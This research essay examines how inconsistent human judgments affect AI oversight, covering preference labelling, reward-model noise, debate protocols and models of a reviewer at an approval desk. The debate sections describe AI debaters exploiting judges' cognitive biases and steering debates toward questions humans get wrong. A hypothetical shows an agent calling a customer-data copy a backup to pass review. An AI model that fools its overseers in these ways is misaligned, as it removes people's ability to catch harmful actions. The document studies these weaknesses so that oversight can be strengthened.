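- A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering. Someone gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The remedy is to ask a better question.
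- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task. One person gave a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's message a 47 and a 1, and probably hadn't read it properly when giving the 47. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, and usually stays stable when the time, wording or order changes. Developers can train on it, and should preserve differences between people.

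Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions can't be used to estimate how common each type is among ordinary labels, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ones. They also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes. People gave these scores during conversations, so what came before a greeting might also have affected its score.

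The paper proposes four diagnostics. Temporal consistency is the ordinary repeat test, which compares a person's answers to the same question at different times. Framing consistency compares answers when the question is reworded, and order consistency compares answers when the options are reordered. Cross-item consistency checks whether a person takes a coherent position across different questions about the same value, such as privacy.

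To study the effect of framing, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. They found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

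People rated the first reactor request about 15 points higher on average than the second, which suggests that many saw a real difference in the wording and were not simply being inconsistent. The two versions of a question about finding security flaws in software had nearly identical averages, 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Because these shifts went in both directions and cancelled out, they are better evidence that individuals were inconsistent.

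### The 18.6% result

According to the paper, removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. If so, a developer's choice of annotators could determine the outcome of nearly a fifth of safety judgments.

Ghafouri and colleagues got this result without repeating any cases. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of prompts drawn at random from all those the person had rated. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as in a random set of prompts. They then repeatedly took the majority verdict of five annotators drawn for each prompt, first from everyone, then from people with below-median ratios, and then from people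 with above-median ratios.

According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The headline figure of 18.7% (28 prompts) appears to add these two separate comparisons. Removing the less consistent annotators would then change 17 verdicts, or about 11%. This is still considerable, though the dataset deliberately includes many borderline requests, where a few votes can change the majority.

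The measure may also penalise careful people. A privacy theme could include a question about how schools store grades and a request for a particular child's personal details. Someone who rates the first 10 and the second 90 has distinguished between them, but the large variation gives them a higher inconsistency ratio than someone who rates both 90.

This could also explain why annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that inconsistency tends towards permissiveness, but people who consider nearly everything in a theme harmful would produce the same pattern even if all their ratings reflected stable opinions. Asking both groups to rate the same prompts again a few weeks later would show which explanation is better.

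### Noise, context or real disagreement

Much of this variation may not be error. People may reasonably judge the same answer differently in different circumstances, and they may disagree because they value different things. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the *PluriHarms* dataset on the second idea. They had 100 people rate all 150 prompts, and they treat the disagreement as information that developers should keep.

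Their evidence supports this up to a point. Models fitted to an individual's ratings predicted that person's judgments better than general models did, which would be hard to explain if the differences between people were purely random. However, personal characteristics such as education and experience of online abuse explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of characteristics. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between prompts, which limited how much these characteristics could explain. Because each person rated each prompt only once, the data can't show how much of the remaining disagreement would persist if people rated the prompts again.

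Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of the reply. They agree that someone who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can usefully learn. But a single label looks the same whether it comes from a weak preference, a firm one or none. The following tests can help tell these explanations apart.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
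| Carelessness | Repeat some obvious cases | Answers change even when one option is clearly wrong |
| No settled view | Repeat the case with everything else the same | Answers change in both directions without a pattern |
| Sensitivity to wording or position | Assign different versions at random | Answers shift with the version |
| Reasonable response to context | Restore the original context for some repeats and change it for others | Answers stay the same when the context does, and change when it changes |
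| Real disagreement | Repeat the case with several people | Each person repeats their own answer, but people differ |
| Different readings of the question | Ask people what a key term means, define it, then repeat | Each person is stable, and disagreement shrinks once they share a definition |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently when shown the same case again, so a repeat test alone would make their disagreement look like a difference in values.

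The ratings of meaning collected by Qiu and colleagues show a similar pattern. Of the three similarity scales, this was the one where annotators most often repeated their own ratings exactly, but agreed with each other least. Its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators may have had stable but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, although 24 repeats are too few to be sure.

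Comparing how often reviewers agree with each other and with their own earlier decisions would help to choose a remedy for disagreement. Suppose two reviewers agree on only 60% of requests to share data with contractors. If each makes the same decision 95% of the time when shown a request again, they probably have different rules in mind, and someone should clarify the policy. If each does so only 65% of the time, a clearer policy may still help, but they may also need better information on the screen or a second opinion on hard cases.

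The context test is worth running even though approvals depend more on facts than preferences do. A reviewer might refuse a transfer during a security alert and approve it a week later, and both decisions could be right. If the repeated case leaves out the alert, the desk will count the reviewer's justified change of decision as noise.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Repeat tests can't reveal an error that everyone makes. The researchers in the fingerprint study could measure such errors because they knew which prints came from the same finger. In the first test, 85% of the examiners wrongly ruled out at least one true match. The examiners who later took the second test made this error in 8.8% of their first-test comparisons of matching prints. When they were given 226 of those comparisons again, they repeated the error on 30% of them. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner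 would make the same error on the same pair 19% of the time.

Asking someone else was therefore the better check, since it would have caught about 81% of the errors instead of 70%. A colleague would still have repeated about 19% of them, more than twice the 9% or so expected if examiners made mistakes independently and all pairs were equally hard. The rate was higher because some pairs misled many people.

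The review desk could have a much worse version of this problem. Suppose all ten reviewers refuse any request containing the word "delete" and approve everything else. They would agree with themselves and with one another every time, so their kappa would be a perfect 1. But they would also approve a request to copy customer records to a stranger's account if the agent called it a backup.

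## How much inconsistency training methods can tolerate

Developers can train a model on human judgments that are partly wrong, because training combines many of them. The mathematics of preference training and debate indicates more precisely how much inconsistency each method can tolerate. Both work fairly well despite random mistakes, but much less well when many people make the same mistake.

### How a reward model learns from labels

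In preference training, developers fit a reward model to preference labels, then train an AI model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual way to connect scores to labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is about 2.718, and the chance of preferring A depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is 1 higher, and 95% if A's score is 3 higher.

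To fit the reward model, the software calculates the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice in each labelled pair. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. The software adjusts the reward model slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats this over many thousands of pairs.

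The formula therefore allows for inconsistency. If 80% of labels on some kind of pair favour A, the best-fitting lead for A is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.39. If someone swaps 30% of those labels at random, the share favouring A falls to 62% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and the lead falls to 0.49. Random swaps shrink the lead but can't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels.

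However, the formula depends only on the two scores, so it gives the same chance of preferring A no matter who is asked, how the question is worded or which answer comes first. It also can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the labellers always want a short answer and half always want a long one, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared about length.

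### From repeat agreement to accuracy

A repeat test can give a rough idea of how accurate labels are, if we're willing to make some assumptions. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and a person picks it with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier choices. The person gives the same answer twice by being right both times or wrong both times, so:

repeat agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

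The ChatGPT users who judged pairs of answers again after three days repeated 68% of their preferences. Setting the formula equal to 0.68 gives *p* = 0.80 (0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68). It also gives *p* = 0.20, because a person who is usually wrong can be just as consistent as one who is usually right.

If *p* is 0.80, each vote has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and a majority of three independent votes is right about 90% of the time.

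But 80% accuracy is the best case for this level of agreement. A person who knows the answer to 36% of the pairs and guesses on the rest would also repeat 68% of their choices (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but would be right only 68% of the time. More votes from similar people wouldn't help, because they would all be guessing on the hard pairs. The table compares this case with cases where people share errors. All the figures are invented.

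| How people judge | Repeat agreement | One vote is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of very many is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time on every pair | 68% | 80% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Know 36% of pairs, guess on the rest | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| All wrong on the same 10% of pairs, right 89% of the time on the rest | 82% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| All wrong on the same 20% of pairs, right on the rest | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

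A single vote is right 80% of the time in three of the four rows. Among those three, voting helps least where repeat agreement is highest.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured shared errors in "juries" of AI judges. On one benchmark, the errors of jurors from the same model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models, where 0 would mean independent errors. Predictions of the juries' accuracy were off by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed independence, and by less than one when they allowed for the correlation. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independence would predict.

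People may share fewer errors than copies of one model, but there is little evidence that voting helps them much either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate between two AI models. In the main debate condition, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Group votes that pooled judgments from two conditions were right 62.5% of the time after the debate. Individuals in roughly the same pool were already right about 61% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than from voting.

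Carro and colleagues also set up panels of identical AI judges and instructed most members of each panel to hold the same false belief. Majority voting preserved the error, and enlarging the panel from three judges to seven did not help.

### What happens when labels are wrong

Wu, who ran the swapped-choice study, also measured how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu made five versions of a set of 160,800 labelled pairs from a public dataset, randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. Wu then trained reward models on each version, starting from language models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

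The first measure was how far, on average, a reward model scored the answer people had chosen above the other answer. According to a fitted curve, the small model's lead halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's lead halved at 32.6%. These results are about what one would expect from the formula. For a pair on which 80% of labels agree, the best-fitting lead halves when about 22% of labels are swapped.

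The second measure was accuracy, which developers normally check. It is the share of test pairs on which the reward model scored the chosen answer higher. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20%, and 4.5 with 30%. Even with 50% swapped, which left no information in the labels, it fell by only 17.4 points, because the model trained on the original labels had been right on only about two thirds of the pairs.

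Accuracy is a poor warning because it measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. It can also hide changes that cancel out. With 30% of labels swapped, the small reward model preferred a different answer from the model trained on uncorrupted labels on about 20% of test pairs, but some of those changes brought it into agreement with the human label, which offset others that did the opposite.

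To see whether this would affect the answers users get, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. Selecting from 64 answers instead of taking one at random raised that score by 0.335 for a reward model trained on unaltered labels, and by about zero for one trained with half the labels swapped.

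Every corrupted reward model still gave higher scores to the answers it selected as the number of answers grew. This is unavoidable, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of any eight of them. A rising score from the reward model used to select answers is therefore no evidence that the selected answers are getting better.

Wu's referee learned from the same human labels as the others, so the experiment can show that choices drifted away from those labels, but not whether the labels were right.

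### Errors on close calls

Wu also compared two ways of swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping labels on the pairs with the widest leads left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the small model's preferences differed from the uncorrupted model's on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random.

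This matters because people are probably least consistent on close calls. Wu attributes the result to reward models learning disproportionately from close pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula supports only part of this explanation. A correctly labelled pair with a lead of 3 has little effect on training, because the model already gives the right label a 95% chance. But if someone swaps that label, the pair affects training about twice as much as a close pair does. Swaps on clear pairs should therefore do a lot of damage too, so the result is worth repeating on other data before anyone relies on it.

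### Why swapped labels are only a stand-in

The halving points of 16.3% and 32.6% exclude errors already in the original labels, so they are not limits on how many mistakes labellers can make. Wu cites 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its labellers, and infers that 10% to 15% of labels were wrong. The error rate would be higher if the researchers and labellers were equally accurate and erred independently. The repeat-agreement formula would then apply, and 63% agreement would mean that each was right about 75% of the time. In that case, swapping another 16.3% of labels would leave about a third of all labels wrong.

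Production reward models are also usually larger than the ones Wu tested, and may tolerate more swaps. The larger of Wu's two models tolerated more than the smaller one, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Labellers don't make mistakes at random. Suppose labellers on medical questions usually prefer a confident answer to a correct but cautious one, and that this affects 5% of all labels. Random swaps at that rate would do little harm, but these errors all favour confidence, so the reward model could learn that confident medical answers are better. Testing it on more labels from the same people wouldn't reveal the problem, because those labels would contain the same mistake. The reward model's measured accuracy might even be higher for having learned it.

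Software can also produce systematic errors. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of scored AI answers. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Human judgment as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that, under certain conditions, a human judge can settle a very long argument between two AI models by judging a single step. The proof required a mathematical description of the judge.

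They treat human judgment as an oracle, a computer science term for something that answers questions without showing how. Each question has a fixed probability of getting a yes, and each answer is drawn at random, independently of earlier ones. The oracle can give different answers to the same question, but fatigue, learning and memory never affect them. An investigator would like reviewer 14 to behave this way.

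One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan includes many judgments, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

1. The first model carries out the plan step by step. At each judgment, it states the probability that a person would say yes, for example three quarters for "this study has a clear flaw".
2. Both models supply a random number, and the combination decides whether that step counts as a yes or a no. Neither model can control the result alone.
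3. The second model can stop the debate at any step by objecting to the stated probability.
4. Human raters then answer that one question many times. If the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters, the first model wins. Otherwise the second model wins.

A small error at each step could still be a problem if there are many steps. Suppose a plan rejects a conclusion if any of 1,000 checks finds a flaw. If raters never report flaws that aren't there, a sound conclusion always passes. But if the chance of a false report is 0.001 on each check, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, so the plan would usually reject a sound conclusion. A change of 0.001 would be hard to notice in a single judgment.

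The theorem therefore requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far small shifts can add up. If no judgment's probability moves by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer must move by at most *K* times that amount. For the plan above, *K* is at least 630. If the probability of a final yes were instead the average of the 1,000 probabilities, shifting each of them by 0.001 would move it by only 0.001, and *K* would be 1.

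Under this condition, the theorem guarantees that the first model can win at least 60% of the time when its claim is correct, whatever the second model does. When the claim is wrong, the second model can keep the first model's win rate to at most 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between these two rates. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument.

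The method therefore saves human effort only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for 1,000 steps. Even when *K* = 1, raters would have to answer the disputed question about 20 million times with the published constants. Researchers usually choose the constants in such a proof for convenience, so a practical version might need far fewer answers.

### What the theorem assumes about people

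The assumption of independent answers is more realistic if each answer comes from a different person. One person can't answer the same question thousands of times independently, but thousands of people chosen at random could each answer it once without talking to each other. The fixed probability would then be the share of the group they were chosen from who would say yes.

The more serious assumption is that using human answers throughout the long plan would lead to the truth. Suppose 75% of raters see a flaw in a sound study because its statistics are unfamiliar. The first model wins that step by predicting 75%, and would lose if it said the study was sound. The theorem guarantees only that a short debate will usually reach the result that the full plan would have reached with those raters, even if that result is wrong.

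Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on some set of questions. They also assume the AI models can predict human answers very accurately, which may not be true.

### Systematic human error in later debate work

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate had made an AI system safe. They expect random human errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones. A developer would need evidence that systematic errors stay below some limit. Trial debates on mathematics could provide some, though it might not carry over to other subjects. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the limit should be, and expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

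One experiment suggests how an AI debater could cause errors that lean one way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. Verdicts moved toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. The researchers used such debates only if the technique had swayed at least one AI judge, so this kind of rhetoric may have a smaller effect in general. The effect could also be larger with debaters trained to find what works on people, which these were not.

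Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four mystery stories, and the correct side always spoke first in the same two, which may just have been easier.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate that could survive some systematic error. If people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which ones, the model disputing a claim may overwrite the human answers to any 1% of questions. A claim could win only if its support would survive any such set of errors, so a claim that depends on one judgment would lose because the disputing model could overwrite that judgment.

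It is hard to decide which set of questions the 1% should be measured over. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but AI debaters trained against human judges could steer almost every debate toward those questions. The judges would then be wrong most of the time, even though the original measurement was correct.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure the error rate on questions without known answers. Irving replies that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes give better answers to compare against. Another option is to raise the assumed error rate until the method stops being useful, then lower it slightly. Irving concedes that this isn't a great solution. It would base the assumed rate on what keeps the method useful rather than on how often people are wrong.

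*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises fragile arguments. Suppose an AI model claims that most of 99 papers support its conclusion. If it says that 50 do, its opponent can win by pointing out that a single mistake would overturn the majority. If it says that 66 do, the majority claim is false only if at least 17 of those are wrong. In that case, the opponent has about a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake by checking one of the 66 at random, so a few checks will probably expose the false claim.

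This protects against scattered errors, but 17 mistakes may share a cause. If 17 papers used the same faulty dataset, that one flaw would overturn the conclusion, and judges who didn't recognise it would approve whichever of those papers the opponent picked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI safety research contains many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A post version of the paper adds that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

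The 2026 debate paper still treats the human judge as an oracle, known only through answers to questions. The paper proves that, under this restriction, no protocol can solve the kind of problem it studies in substantially fewer steps than its own protocol. To do better, researchers would have to add assumptions about how people judge.

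## Predicting a reviewer's decision with a model

An investigator who can't rerun reviewer 14 could fit a model to reviewer 14's past decisions and run the model instead. Psychologists began modeling people's decisions this way around 1960 with simple equations, and researchers now also use language models.

### Estimating how a reviewer weighs the facts

Judgment analysis estimates how much weight a person gives each cue when judging a case. The researcher records a numerical value for every cue in each case, collects the person's judgments, and fits a linear regression to find the weights that most closely reproduce those judgments.

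Suppose reviewer 14 rates 200 old requests for risk from 0 to 10, and the desk codes three cues as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The regression might produce this equation (all figures invented):

risk score = 1.5 + 0.4 × (destination outside the company) + 1.2 × (customer records) + 5.0 × (deletes data)

A request to copy customer records to a stranger's account scores 3.1, while a request to delete an empty test folder scores 6.5. The destination apparently has almost no effect on this reviewer's ratings. The reviewer might consider the destination unimportant, or might not have seen the account owner's name because the screen kept it in a closed panel.

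Risk ratings are better for this purpose than ordinary approval decisions, because reviewers rarely refuse. The sample should also vary the cues separately. If nearly every outside transfer contains customer records, the regression can't show which of the two worried the reviewer.

The weights in the equation describe a pattern in the person's decisions, but may not describe how the person thinks. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) writes that such equations are probably inappropriate for explaining how clinicians combine cues, but reports little controversy about their power to predict clinicians' decisions.

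### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens: people can't observe the truth directly, so they judge it through cues. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give the equation that later researchers derived from this idea:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Every term is a correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

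| Term | Meaning | Invented value for reviewer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| r_a (achievement) | How closely the reviewer's ratings follow the true risk | 0.47, from the equation |
| R_e (predictability) | How closely the best weighting of the cues follows the true risk | 0.70 |
| R_s (consistency) | How closely the reviewer's own equation reproduces the reviewer's ratings | 0.75 |
| G (knowledge) | How closely the reviewer's equation agrees with the best weighting | 0.80 |
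| C (unmodelled knowledge) | How closely the reviewer's departures from their equation follow the part of the risk that the best weighting misses | 0.10 |

The first term of the equation is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.42, and the second is 0.10 × 0.71 × 0.66, or about 0.05. Their sum, 0.47, is the correlation between the reviewer's ratings and the true risk.

If the desk used the reviewer's equation instead of the reviewer, R_s would be 1 and the second half would be zero. The correlation with the true risk would be G × R_e, or 0.56, so the equation would do better than the reviewer. The reviewer would do better only if C were above about 0.30, which could happen if the reviewer, like the neonatal nurses, noticed valid signs that nobody had coded as cues.

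A reviewer can follow a repeatable rule and still have a low R_s. For example, a reviewer might refuse only transfers that both leave the company and contain customer records. A simple sum of cues can't reproduce that rule, but a repeat test would help to distinguish this reviewer from an inconsistent one.

### Why models of clinicians beat the clinicians

Goldberg tested the idea with 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients. They used 11 scores from a personality test to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the equation matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist's own ratings did. The typical correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the equations and 0.28 for the psychologists.

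When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still won 72% of the comparisons. Their earlier wins were therefore not due only to fitting and testing on the same patients.

Goldberg's explanation is that a bored, tired or distracted clinician judges identical profiles differently on different days. These random errors can only reduce accuracy, and an equation doesn't make them. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings also removed much of the inconsistency. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while an equation fitted to it reached only 0.33. The desk might therefore gain more from asking several reviewers than from modelling one, though using several reviewers would cost more.

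Kaufmann and Wittmann combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks. Models beat people in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain averaged 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and the gain over experts could be due to chance. In one study, clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests beat their own equations by about 0.15.

When the true answers are available, modelling them directly usually works better than modelling the judge. In Goldberg's data, the equation that best fit the actual diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46 with them.

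### Models of individual judges

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, wanted to know whether two judges would decide the same case differently. Recruiting judges for an experiment was impractical, so Zambrano modelled them instead, using child custody rulings from French appeal courts. The best models of individual judges reached an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false predictions) of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. Models of one judge did not predict other judges' rulings well.

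This suggests that judges have personal patterns, but the comparison favors the individual models. It compares the best of many models with a single general one, and a judge who nearly always chose the mother would be easy to predict. Children went to live with their mother in 59% of rulings in Bourges and 74% in Montpellier, so some of a judge's apparent style may come from the local mix of cases.

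A general-purpose language model can't replace a model of the individual reviewer. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant, though legally irrelevant, influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. That may make GPT-4o the better judge, but also a poor predictor of the human judges' decisions.

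### Simulating people from interviews

A regression needs many judgments of similar cases, but a language model can try to predict a person's answers to questions they have never answered, if it has enough other information about them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that participant's answers to survey questions. The participants also answered the questions themselves, twice, two weeks apart.

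In the original headline result, the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did after two weeks. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this 85% is not the share of answers the simulations got right.

It is fairer to compare a model's score with people's own consistency than with perfection, because a model can't be expected to predict random changes of mind. But dividing the score by that consistency makes weak predictors look good too. The table shows results from a November 2026 revision of the paper, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

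| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Divided by the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on this measure without any knowledge of the individual. The best simulation's 92% is a real achievement, but it is easy to overestimate, because it covers only about two thirds of the distance from 75% to people's own consistency.

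A model can also predict a person's choices more accurately than the person repeats them. In the earlier example, a person who picked the better answer 80% of the time repeated only 68% of their choices. A model that always predicted the better answer would match 80% of those choices.

The simulations did worse on economic games played for real money. Adding interviews and surveys did not help, and none of these simulations predicted the size of people's choices appreciably better than simply guessing the average choice. A reviewer's description of their own attitude to risk may likewise be a poor guide to what they approve.

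### Where simulated individuals fell short

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used a language model to simulate people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulated answers with the same people's real answers in 19 new studies. Average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between simulated and real answers to the same question averaged only 0.20, so the simulations captured little of how people differed from one another.

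The simulations also accepted hiring algorithms more readily than the real people did, and tended to show perfect knowledge where people made mistakes. A simulated reviewer with similar errors could trust AI more than the real reviewer does and catch details that the real one would miss.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* how a simulation can seem accurate while revealing little about an individual. If most people's answers to a question are near 70 out of 100, predicting 70 for everyone will usually be close. In all four datasets they examined, predicting each question's average answer was more accurate than using the language model's predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

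In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation around the average answers was stable, so random answering was not the main reason the model failed. Most of this stable part was specific to particular questions, as with a reviewer who is strict about deletions but relaxed about transfers. The language model recovered about a tenth of that part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Richer descriptions and other models left most of it unrecovered, and the two fine-tuned models recovered less than the originals.

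Park and colleagues' best prompted simulations beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points. They used a newer model, and their interviews covered subjects related to many of the survey questions. Ahn and colleagues found that their language model recovered much more about individuals on policy questions than on other subjects. This suggests that a reviewer's past decisions on similar requests would be more useful to the desk than a long interview about the reviewer's life.

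The desk also needs a baseline, because always predicting "approve" would be right 97% of the time without any information about the reviewer. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) uses a better measure for judges, the gain in accuracy when the model receives a profile based on the judge's past opinions.

### Would the reviewer have refused without the AI?

If an AI assistant recommended approving the storage request, an investigator might ask whether reviewer 14 would have refused it without that advice. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) defines the AI as the cause of a decision if the person would have decided differently without it. In a "counterfactual hit" the AI changes a wrong decision into a right one, and in a "counterfactual miss" it changes a right decision into a wrong one.

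A model can estimate this only if it has examples of the reviewer working without advice. The desk could proceed as follows.

1. Hide the recommendation on a randomly chosen tenth of requests.
2. Fit one model to the reviewer's decisions on those requests and another to the decisions made with advice.
3. Test each model on decisions that it has not seen, checking refusals separately.
4. Run both models on the storage request and compare the predicted chances of refusal.

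Even perfect predictions of how often a reviewer approves requests wouldn't show whether advice changed a particular decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reviewer would approve 30 of 100 similar requests without advice and 60 with it. At least 30 of the 60 approvals must then be due to the advice, but all 60 could be, if the advice also led the reviewer to refuse the 30 requests they would otherwise have approved. The chance that the advice led to any particular approval is therefore between 50% and 100%.

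Past use of the assistant can also affect a reviewer's decisions when the advice is hidden. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes that cognitive biases link a person's decisions across cases. For example, a reviewer who gets advice on nine requests out of ten may have lost the habit of checking the tenth.

The desk could try to answer the question with a simulation based on interviews instead of an experiment. But across five experiments, the effects in Park and colleagues' simulations, which were based on interviews and surveys, were larger than the real effects by a median factor of 4.9. The simulated and real effect sizes were still highly correlated (0.92), so such simulations might help the desk choose which screen changes to test on people.

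### Choosing cases for a second look

A model of reviewer 14 can flag decisions that depart from the reviewer's usual pattern. If the model predicted a 90% chance of refusal and the reviewer approved the request in four seconds, a colleague should probably look at the request without being told why it was selected. The reviewer may have made a mistake, or may have had information that the model lacked.

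The closest test of this is *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which asked 205 people whether an imagined AI assistant could share various kinds of their personal data. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their other decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 69% for always predicting "allow". It wrongly predicted permission for 15.2% of refusals. On the quarter of decisions where it was most confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%.

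The test counted only firm answers, "always share" or "never share", which are probably easier to predict than hesitant ones. Accuracy also varied between participants. One participant generally shared travel and health data but refused to share financial and social data, and the model was right about that person only 49% of the time.

With the same error rates, a model would be much less useful at the desk. Of the 600 refusals each month, it would predict about 509 correctly. But it would also predict refusal for about 2,870 of the 19,400 approvals, so only 15% of its predicted refusals would be correct. The desk should therefore send only the most confident disagreements for a second look.

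Such a model also goes out of date. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates among people reviewing AI agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviews. A model fitted to a reviewer's early decisions would flag more and more of the later ones. This could be a useful warning that standards are slipping, or the reviewer may have learned which requests are safe.

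### Errors the model copies

Modelling a reviewer removes inconsistency but keeps the reviewer's mistaken weights. In the lens model equation, R_s rises to 1 while G stays the same. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share misconceptions about the value of some information, a model built from their judgments will also use that information badly. Combining the models of all ten reviewers wouldn't remove a mistake they share.

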